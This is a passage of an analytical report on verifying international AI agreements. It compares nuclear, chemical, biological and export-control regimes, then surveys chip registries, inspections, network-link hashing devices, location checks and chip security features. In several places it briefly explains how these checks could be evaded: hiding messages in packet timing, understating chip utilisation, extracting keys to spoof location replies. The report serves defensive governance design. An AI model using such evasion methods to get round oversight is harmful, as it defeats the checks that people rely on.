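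Later sensors were much better. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a network of about 300 stations. Some monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when its signal reaches different stations, and use wind patterns to trace particles back to their source. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

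The treaty has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries and several have refused, so its on-site inspections are unavailable. Even if it were in force, an inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 states on its executive council. The sensors can detect tests without inspections because a nuclear explosion sends a signal through the whole planet. A training run sends no comparable signal, so a worldwide sensor network is one of the less useful precedents for AI oversight.

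### Missile factories and warhead counts

The first US–Soviet limits on missiles, agreed in 1972, relied on satellites for verification because the Soviet Union rejected inspections as a cover for espionage. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles and let each country station inspectors permanently at the gate of a missile factory in the other.

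The banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains, so satellites could not tell them apart. Up to 30 monitors therefore lived near the factory, though they never had to enter it. A fence with sensors forced anything large enough to be a missile through a few guarded exits, where the monitors measured the cargo and, when necessary, X-rayed it.

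Baker suggests similar gates at chip factories. They would be harder to run, because a missile needs a large vehicle whereas someone could carry a box of chips out by hand. Monitors would have to search much smaller loads or combine the gates with checks on the factory's chip output.

The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under the INF Treaty. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban on such missiles remained. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. According to Baker, American intelligence took about five years from the start of the missile's development to make the accusation. Baker tentatively considers that adequate, because five years after the accusation Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

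New START, a 2010 US–Russian treaty, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers and could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose and put a soft cover over the warheads so that the inspectors could count them by their bulges without seeing their design.

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last binding transparency rules for US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, according to *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026).

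Strong verification was never the norm in arms control. Nearly 40% of agreements have no oversight at all, according to Uppsala University (2026). Its researchers say that independent inspection systems were built between the 1970s and the 1990s, and that verified compliance has declined for thirty years.

Baker wrote in 2023 that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty had no known major failure. He was counting violations that inspectors failed to detect, so later events do not contradict him. But a system can also stop working without deception. Russia openly suspended New START, and Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is public.

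### Chips and fissile material

Baker compares verification of AI chips with nuclear accountancy. Both cover items that inspectors can count and that have legitimate uses. High-end chip production is more concentrated than uranium mining and enrichment, which should make new chips easier to track than new nuclear material.

The sampling formula gives a rough idea of the work. In March 2026 there were about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Treating each as one chip, and assuming a complete register, the number of random checks for a 90% chance of noticing a loss is:

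| Missing chips | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 460 |
| 5,000 | about 9,300 |
| 758 | about 61,000 |

Repeating the check monthly would multiply these numbers by 12. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items and verify 25,000 seals a year, so checking for a frontier-sized loss every month would be well within existing practice. But checking for 758 missing chips every month would take over 700,000 checks a year. Random sampling also can't detect chips that smugglers kept off the register from the start, because it only selects registered chips.

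Chips also lack some of the properties that make fissile material easier to monitor. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. A chip used in a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions.

The biggest difference may be that physics roughly fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs. The IAEA has used 8 kg as its "significant quantity" for decades, and even its critics want only a one-time correction. An equivalent threshold for AI would need constant revision as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year, a rate that would cut 8 kg to about 100 grams in four years.

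### Data centres and enrichment plants

Large data centres, like enrichment plants, are industrial sites with legitimate civil uses. Governments have disclosed sensitive sites before. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

The number of inspections also looks manageable. Monthly visits to the 99 data centres that Epoch AI was tracking, and to the 190 or so that it may have missed on the earlier estimate, would take about 3,500 inspections a year. That is slightly more than the number of verification activities the IAEA carried out in 2024. Baker made a similar comparison in 2023 and concluded, from calculations he calls extremely rough, that direct inspection costs would probably be roughly similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards.

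But monthly visits to data centres would often be too infrequent. The IAEA can leave a month between inspections of highly enriched uranium because converting it into bomb components takes weeks. The 29-day training run in the earlier example would pass Scher and colleagues' upper limit of 10^24 FLOP after about seven hours, and Colossus 2 could complete the whole run in two days. To make bomb material, an enrichment plant has to rearrange its centrifuges or change how it feeds them, whereas a data centre can switch to a forbidden job by loading different software. Inspectors would need a continuous record of what the chips were doing, in addition to visits.

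Such a record is more sensitive than a uranium account. Daley argues that a monitor who can tell the size of a training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, which sites do military work and how a company trains its models. A country worried about this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the worry about spying. Better AI worsens the problem because it can extract more secrets from the same records.

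Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that confirm a necessary fact without revealing related secrets, as New START did by letting inspectors count warheads under soft covers. Daley wants AI monitoring to have this property, which he calls "filterability", but he concedes that nobody knows whether monitoring of frontier compute could achieve it against a hostile state. Counting covered warheads is also much simpler than determining the purpose of a computation.

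### Copyable models and physical warheads

A trained model is the AI counterpart of a finished weapon, but the comparison mostly fails because a model can be copied. A country that destroys a missile in front of inspectors has one missile fewer, but one that deletes a model may have another copy on a disk, and inspectors have no reliable way to search for every copy.

Stolen bomb designs are a closer match to AI models, since both can be copied. Libya obtained a design from the Khan network. But building a bomb from a design also takes fissile material, which remains hard to make, whereas a model runs on chips that companies sell and rent by the million. Late detection therefore does more harm with AI. If inspectors discover that a state has diverted enough uranium for one bomb, other governments may still have time to prevent a second, but the owner of a forbidden model discovered after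 training may already have made thousands of copies.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, that governments are competing for computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and that treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap is a category error. This is a good objection to a treaty that would count models the way New START counted warheads. It is less convincing against safeguards, because the IAEA inspects a civil industry rather than counting weapons. Governments value that industry for its energy and, in some cases, for military reasons, and the IAEA concentrates on the few inputs that are essential to making a bomb.

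Daley accepts the nuclear comparison for verification methods but doubts that it extends to motives. Some nuclear treaties rested on each superpower's belief that the other could destroy it whatever happened. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has less reason to accept limits or give its rival advance warning.

### Building a system in stages

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on large training runs, provided that researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to check how chips have been used. He also wants governments to start with a limited system that they can expand later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew this way. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research and experimental reactors, then all declared facilities and, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, undeclared ones. American and Soviet inspectors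 examined intermediate-range missiles before they examined long-range ones.

Nuclear verification grew slowly, however. Almost thirty years passed between the signing of the NPT and the Additional Protocol, and states accepted the wider inspection powers only after the shock of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Scientists from different countries spent two decades testing methods for the comprehensive test ban, partly before governments were ready to negotiate it. Daley thinks AI oversight cannot wait that long. He suggests that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists begin joint tests now, in short cycles and without official backing if necessary.

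## What chemical, biological and export-control regimes achieved

Few organisations handle enriched uranium, but thousands of ordinary factories make or use chemicals that could go into weapons. AI chips are more like the chemicals, because companies in many industries own them for lawful reasons. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of the chemical stockpiles that governments declared, but until Syria's government fell, they could not find the weapons it had hidden. No inspectorate exists for biological weapons. The states that coordinate export controls have struggled in recent years to agree on what to control.

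### Lists, thresholds and routine inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a quantity that fits that purpose. The ban therefore covers poisons not yet invented. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that members comply.

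Inspectors could not track every chemical on the market, so negotiators drew up three lists, called schedules, and added a broad category for other organic chemicals.

| Category | Example | Who has to declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no civil use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Nearly all producers, except laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine |
| Schedule 2: limited civil use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Plants that make, process or use more than 1 tonne a year (less for a few very toxic chemicals) |
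| Schedule 3: large-scale civil use | Phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or plants that make more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The last category is the most similar to a large data centre. Its facilities make none of the listed chemicals, but some have equipment that could make a nerve agent.

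Companies report to a national authority, which reports to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, states declare past activity within 90 days of the end of the year. They declare planned activity at least 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 chemicals and at least 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. An AI treaty could have developers announce large training runs in advance in the same way. According to the OPCW (2026), 66 states with something to declare met the deadline for 2025, and six others reported on time that they had nothing to declare.

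The OPCW then chooses sites to inspect, partly at random. It gives Schedule 2 plants 48 hours' notice and most others five days. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration, look for signs of Schedule 1 production and sometimes take samples.

Before the pandemic the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year, but for 2024 and 2025 it planned only 200. More than 4,000 sites are open to inspection in the "other organic chemicals" category alone. If all 200 inspections went to 4,000 such sites, chosen evenly, the chance that a given site had a visit within ten years would be:

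1 − (1 − 200/4,000)^10 ≈ 40%

The real chance of an inspection is lower, because the OPCW also has to visit plants that handle chemicals on the three schedules. A company that made a forbidden chemical for a few months would probably not see an inspector in that time.

OPCW members agreed to return to 241 inspections in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, but the organisation may not be able to afford them. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December and review its plans for 2027 (TASS, *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting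 December 1*, 2026).

An AI inspectorate funded the same way would probably also have the United States as its largest contributor. The United States, which has the most data centres to inspect, could then weaken the inspectorate by withholding money, without leaving the treaty.

### Managed access

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their recipes. From the late 1980s, while governments were still negotiating, several of them ran trial inspections at working plants to find out what an inspector needed to see. The convention's answer is managed access, which lets the host of a challenge inspection limit what inspectors see. The host may:

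- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays;
- log off computers;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- let inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to a room.

A host that holds something back has to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way.

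The restriction on samples has a technical solution. Inspectors use an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and compares each with a library of known chemicals. In its "blinded" mode, the software reports only matches with chemicals relevant to the convention, so the inspectors do not learn what else the plant makes. This comes close to the "filterability" that Daley wants from AI monitoring, but it works because chemists know what reading sarin produces, and a forbidden training run has no equivalent signature.

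The OPCW also has to protect the information its inspectors collect. It classifies confidential information by sensitivity, and a commission of member states' nominees can settle disputes about leaks. The OPCW's deputy head described the confidentiality policy as essential because the inspections are intrusive (*Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

### Challenge inspections

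A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any place in that country, declared or not.

1. The request goes to the OPCW and its Executive Council, a group of 41 member states. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes 31 votes.
2. The OPCW gives the suspected state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The state may not refuse.
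3. Inspectors watch the exits of the site while the two sides agree on its boundary and on how much access they will have.
4. The state has to let them inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. They can stay for 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

Five days can therefore pass between the notice and the search. That delay is tolerable for nerve agents, because their breakdown products can stay in soil and on walls for much longer. It would be too long for AI, because Colossus 2 could start and finish the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example in two days.

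Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements to find lessons for AI. They count the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections among the inspection powers that have been crucial to such agreements. But no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in the almost 30 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The power may have deterred cheating, though that would be hard to measure. Governments may also have been reluctant to reveal their intelligence, or to risk an embarrassing search that found nothing. Members of an AI treaty with an equally strong right of inspection could also never use it.

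### Declared stockpiles and hidden ones

Eight states declared chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after the convention's final deadline.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* blames Russian operatives, which Russia denies. If the British are right, Russia kept an undeclared capability even though inspectors had verified the destruction of everything it declared.

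Much more evidence exists about Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Other countries destroyed the chemicals it handed over, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared.

The inspectors never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), they raised 26 issues from 2014 onwards and had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. In 2017 the Syrian government attacked civilians with sarin at Khan Shaykhun, as Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports.

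Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, where it has a veto. The OPCW's members have no veto, and in 2018 they voted to let the organisation itself identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to a member. Wasil and colleagues say at one point that the OPCW can only report violations to the Security Council, but their account of the suspension contradicts this. The suspension did not, however, make President Bashar al-Assad reveal anything.

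Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened its sites and files. By May 2026 inspectors had a list of more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Assad's government had declared, and had visited more than 20. They reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW put the number at more than 70 and said that searchers had also found ingredients for sarin (The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026)). Other evidence had disappeared, including 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area.

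The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Syria originally had to declare everything first, but in November 2025 members relaxed that condition so that the Executive Council could reward progress. In May 2026 Syria had still not completed any of the required measures. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)).

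For 12 years, the inspectors knew that Syria's account was wrong but could not locate what was missing, and it took a civil war to resolve the discrepancy. An AI overseer could face the same problem if sales records showed more chips than a country had declared.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspection body. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other members or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

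The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention left out inspections partly because many governments thought germs had little military value. Verification would also have been very difficult. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters, and someone who has a few bacteria can grow more in days. An inspector would therefore learn very little from weighing stocks, and there is no useful equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

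The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, secretly expanded its programme around the time it signed. Wasil and colleagues report that Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of this work, employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox. Its scale came to light only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, though the United States already had suspicions. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise until after the Cold War.

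Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of strong verification. The evidence on whether inspections would have helped is mixed. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after the defector Pasechnik had told them what to look for. The equipment they saw convinced them that the work was for weapons, though their hosts insisted it was defensive. Ordinary inspectors without a defector's help could easily have accepted that explanation.

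Governments tried to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. A group of experts called VEREX finished reviewing possible measures in 1993. A separate group of negotiators then worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol under which states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and admitted visitors. Wasil and colleagues mistakenly attribute the protocol to VEREX.

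The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. Wasil and colleagues say in their summary that the United States wanted to protect proprietary information, but in their main text they say that it found the measures too weak. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, made both arguments. He said that a cheat could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities" and that visits would endanger commercial and defence secrets. Daley expects the same conflict between access and secrecy in AI monitoring.

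Members of the Biological Weapons Convention now rely on annual reports about their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. Wasil and colleagues call these reports mandatory, but members are only politically, not legally, obliged to submit them, and many do not.

Talks resumed after a 2022 review conference set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group met for the ninth time in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026 (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). Delegates agreed on some passages but adopted only a brief procedural report. By 27 August their draft main report was in its seventh revision, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They have one more session before their December deadline. Even if they finish, their report will only make recommendations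 and will not create an inspectorate.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The closest parallel to a rogue AI developer is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that made biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of followers, plenty of money and several trained scientists. Its biological attacks failed. In 1993, for example, members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but they used a harmless vaccine strain.

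Aum Shinrikyo's chemists made sarin. The group bought ingredients through front companies and built a plant called Satyan 7 in a village near Mount Fuji, meant to produce tens of tonnes. The plant leaked and never worked properly, so the sarin Aum used came from much smaller batches. In June 1994 members released some in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 they punctured bags of impure sarin on five Tokyo underground trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

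Several people had noticed something beforehand:

- In September 1993 customs officers in Perth found chemicals in the luggage of Aum members, including acid in bottles labelled as hand soap. A court fined two of them. The group went on to test sarin on sheep at a remote Australian ranch.
- In July 1994 villagers near Satyan 7 complained of fumes, and plants there withered.
- In November 1994 a police laboratory found a breakdown product of sarin in soil from the area.
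- On 1 January 1995 a Japanese newspaper reported the finding. Aum shut the plant and destroyed most of its stock, but a member kept some of an ingredient.

Police planned to raid the group on 22 March. The underground attack, which used sarin made from the leftover ingredient, was on 20 March.

Even if the Chemical Weapons Convention had already been in force, routine inspections would almost certainly have missed Aum's plant, Satyan 7, because they go to declared sites and Aum would not have declared it. Its suppliers' records might not have helped either, because one important ingredient, phosphorus trichloride, is on Schedule 3, which requires large producers, but not domestic buyers, to make declarations. A challenge inspection could have found the plant, but another government would have had to suspect it and request one. By November 1994 the Japanese police had better evidence than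 any foreign government was likely to have.

The convention would have helped more through national law, because it requires members to criminalise what it bans for everyone on their territory. Japan had no law against making sarin until April 1995, and the police were wary of raiding a religious organisation. Had that law existed earlier, the soil sample might have been enough to justify a search.

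The OPCW has since paid more attention to such groups. Its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) cites inspections at military and industrial sites and the destruction of stockpiles. These measures make it harder to steal chemical weapons or their ingredients, but they would not reveal a secret plant.

Aum's case partly supports the earlier argument that large secret projects get noticed, because neighbours could smell its big plant. But eight months passed between their complaints and the planned raid, and the attacks needed only small batches. If dangerous AI eventually needed only a small cluster, oversight would depend mostly on national police, and an international body that monitored large sites would add little. However, Aum had money and chemists and still failed to produce sarin in quantity, which is some reason to doubt that every well-funded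 group could train a dangerous model.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War body in which each of the 17 members could block another's sales to communist countries. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the founders agreed on the arrangement in December 1995.

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement maintain two common lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods. Each government puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members tell one another about the dual-use licences they refuse. A member that approves a sale another recently refused must notify the rest, but it can go ahead. The arrangement has no inspectors, and members change the lists only by consensus. China and Taiwan are not members, so the arrangement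 leaves out a leading AI developer and the place where most advanced AI chips are made.

The dual-use list has long included computers above a certain speed. In 2006 the limit was 0.75 trillion operations per second, by a weighted measure of 64-bit arithmetic. By the early 2020s members had raised it to 70 trillion, because ordinary civil computers had become faster and controlling them served little purpose. A safety threshold for AI would have to fall as algorithms improved. Companies would probably resist this, since they like rising limits for freeing them from paperwork.

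Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and consensus has been much harder to reach since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the lists, although members still made small updates. The arrangement's rules allow any member to withhold consent, so Wasil and colleagues go too far in discussing this as non-compliance. The other members cannot expel Russia, because there is no procedure for doing so and creating one would require consensus.

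The EU and several European governments have adopted export controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has blocked additions. In September 2025 the European Commission added items that Russia had blocked, including quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits (WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025)). Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain had already introduced national controls, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. American and European officials have also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, as WorldECR (2024) reported.

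Controls by willing countries are faster to adopt, but exporters may then face different rules in each country, and buyers can look for the weakest. The American chip rules have the same drawback. The deadlock suggests that the consensus-based AI framework China wants at the UN could also stall.

| Regime | What members count | Who inspects | Protection of confidential information | How undeclared activity came to light |
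|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared weapons, and chemicals above set weights | OPCW inspectors | Managed access, blinded instruments and classified reports | In Syria, through gaps in the declaration and attacks, then a new government that opened the sites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No quantities; members report on laboratories and disease outbreaks | Nobody | Members choose what to reveal | In the Soviet Union, through a suspicious anthrax outbreak and then defectors |
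| Wassenaar Arrangement | Listed goods and refused licences | No international body; national customs and licensing officers check exports | Members keep the information they exchange confidential | Through national investigations and intelligence, outside the arrangement |

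## How data centres and chips could be monitored

Because a forbidden training run has no distinctive signature, most designs for AI monitoring rely on keeping track of chips. An overseer would establish how many chips exist, where they are and what they have been computing, so that a large forbidden run would leave some chips or computing time unaccounted for. Checks from outside a data centre expose few of its owner's secrets but cannot establish what the chips are doing. Checks inside can, but they risk exposing trade and military secrets, and much of the technology for them is unfinished.

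### Registries and declarations

A chip registry lists each AI chip with its owner and location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for monitoring AI internationally and found that seven include a registry.

The chip registry would start at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*), so monitors could count what each one produced. Every company that then cut, packaged or shipped the chips would sign for them, and the last holder of a missing batch would have to explain the loss. Owners would report resales and breakages.

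A registry of chip owners does not show who uses the chips. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls Kimi K3 the best Chinese model at the time. It repeats a White House claim that the model's developer, Moonshot AI, trained it on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand through cloud services. A registry would have listed the owner of those chips but not Moonshot.

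Owners and developers would therefore also make declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, separates declarations of ownership from declarations of use. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive, because a full declaration of use would include a model's parameters, training data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

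Developers could submit a hash of each training record instead of handing over the record immediately. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, and altering the file changes the hash. A developer could therefore keep the record and later prove that it had not altered it since submitting the hash.

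Registering new chips would be easier than finding those already sold. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten can match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner. They expect further research to trace much of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, which is ten times the capacity of the cluster in the 10^26 FLOP example.

### Satellites, power and supply chains

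An overseer also needs ways to find undeclared sites. Satellite images can reveal cooling equipment, as in Epoch AI's work, and electricity records can reveal a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, so such a record justifies a closer look at a building but does not prove that it contains AI chips.

Satellites can observe a data centre without the country's permission and without revealing the computations inside. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace. Power records require the electricity company's cooperation and would show how heavily a military site was using its machines. Smaller sites are harder to detect by any of these methods, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite searches to become unreliable below about 10 megawatts.

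Supply-chain records could help with smaller sites. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. If those companies had supplied parts for more chips than the registry listed, the overseer would know that some chips were unregistered, though not where they were.

Monitors could also learn about violations from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends protected whistleblower channels, staff interviews, and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign AI compute much as they track nuclear material, partly because governments may want an agreement before better methods are ready.

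### Inspectors on site

Inspectors inside a data centre can read serial numbers, check for tampering and question staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing them alongside employees in laboratories and data centres, and argues that this and other simple checks would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. That seems optimistic for a site with many thousands of working chips, because a rack of servers looks the same whatever it is computing.

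Inspectors can reliably confirm that a machine is switched off, and Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on this. If monitors cannot verify how some chips are being used, the operator must power them down, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that more physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. This is the best argument that governments could start monitoring soon, but it also means that the earliest agreements would be the most intrusive. The Institute for Progress fears that without better technology, an agreement to slow only the most dangerous AI research could turn into a general halt to AI development.

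To keep inspectors out of sensitive rooms, Shavit suggests that the owner remove the servers holding the selected chips, take out the storage drives and send the rest to a neutral inspection site. Inspectors could also work by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections for enforcing American export controls and rates them as relatively invasive only during setup. It also proposes comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, which it rates as not invasive, and auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer, which it rates as relatively invasive. It argues for starting with export controls because governments could test the methods there before a treaty depended on them.

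### Devices on network links and power supplies

A newly trained model leaves a data centre either through a cable or on a disk that someone carries out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device designed to monitor the links between a data centre and the outside world.

1. The device reads all traffic in both directions and calculates hashes of its contents.
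2. It sends the overseer only the hashes. The owner watches this connection through a passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, and can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The owner stores the original traffic.
4. Later the overseer picks some hashes at random. The owner has to send the matching traffic to a secure facility, which reruns the computation to check that the declared model produced it.

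A cheat could also hide messages in the timing of data packets or in the technical fields that accompany them. The device changes the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers. Both sides help generate the numbers, so neither can choose them.

This would make it hard to export the results of undeclared work, but it would not stop the work itself. It is much better at catching bulk transfers than short messages. Copying out a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would mean sending 2 terabytes. A few sentences written by a forbidden model would be a tiny part of a busy site's traffic, and random checks would almost certainly miss them. The method also depends on guards or cameras to rule out hidden transmitters.

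The overseer sees only hashes until the secure facility opens the samples, but the owner has to store everything the device hashed, including customers' conversations, for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. This estimate excludes the replay step, which is difficult because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time. Their design builds on the "digital perimeters" in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Ben Harack and colleagues, which would also commit an owner to a record of a cluster's traffic.

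Devices inside a data centre could monitor training directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes logging a random sample of the data that passes between servers and checking whether it fits the declared work. The most secure versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Sensors that measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals would reveal less. The overseer would compare the work the chips could have done with the total the developer declared. In 30 days, the example cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 FLOP at 40% of its top speed. Suppose the developer declares only 8 × 10^25 FLOP and says its software ran the chips at 31% of their top speed. That explanation would be plausible, and it would hide a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold. The overseer therefore needs good models of how fast each kind of job should run, which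 researchers have yet to develop.

Owners would worry that monitoring devices contained hidden functions for spying or sabotage. The 2025 working paper suggests using simple designs that both sides have examined, strictly limiting what the devices can transmit, and dismantling a random sample of them.

### Location checks

A registry is wrong as soon as an owner secretly moves a chip. To check a chip's location remotely, a server in a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets a maximum distance:

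distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would not show whether the chip was in Malaysia or Thailand, but using servers in several places can narrow the area.

A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. A government may still not want others to know where its military chips are, and it may keep them off the internet, which would prevent them from replying to the check. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a different machine near the server can then answer in its place. An overseer would need a network of servers, well-protected keys and occasional visits to confirm that chips are where their answers indicate.

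The Institute for Progress supports the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on chips, designed to protect privacy. The bill is mainly meant to prevent smuggling, but the same checks could keep an international registry up to date.

### Security features inside the chips

Chips could record their own activity. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software, which could include a logging program. Confidential Computing lets two parties combine encrypted data in a program both have read in advance, without either seeing the other's data. Chips with these features could sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a model.

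According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, certificates produced by security features in the chips give the fullest view of what the chips compute, because every other method has to infer it from outside. The certificates could keep the details confidential if the security features worked.

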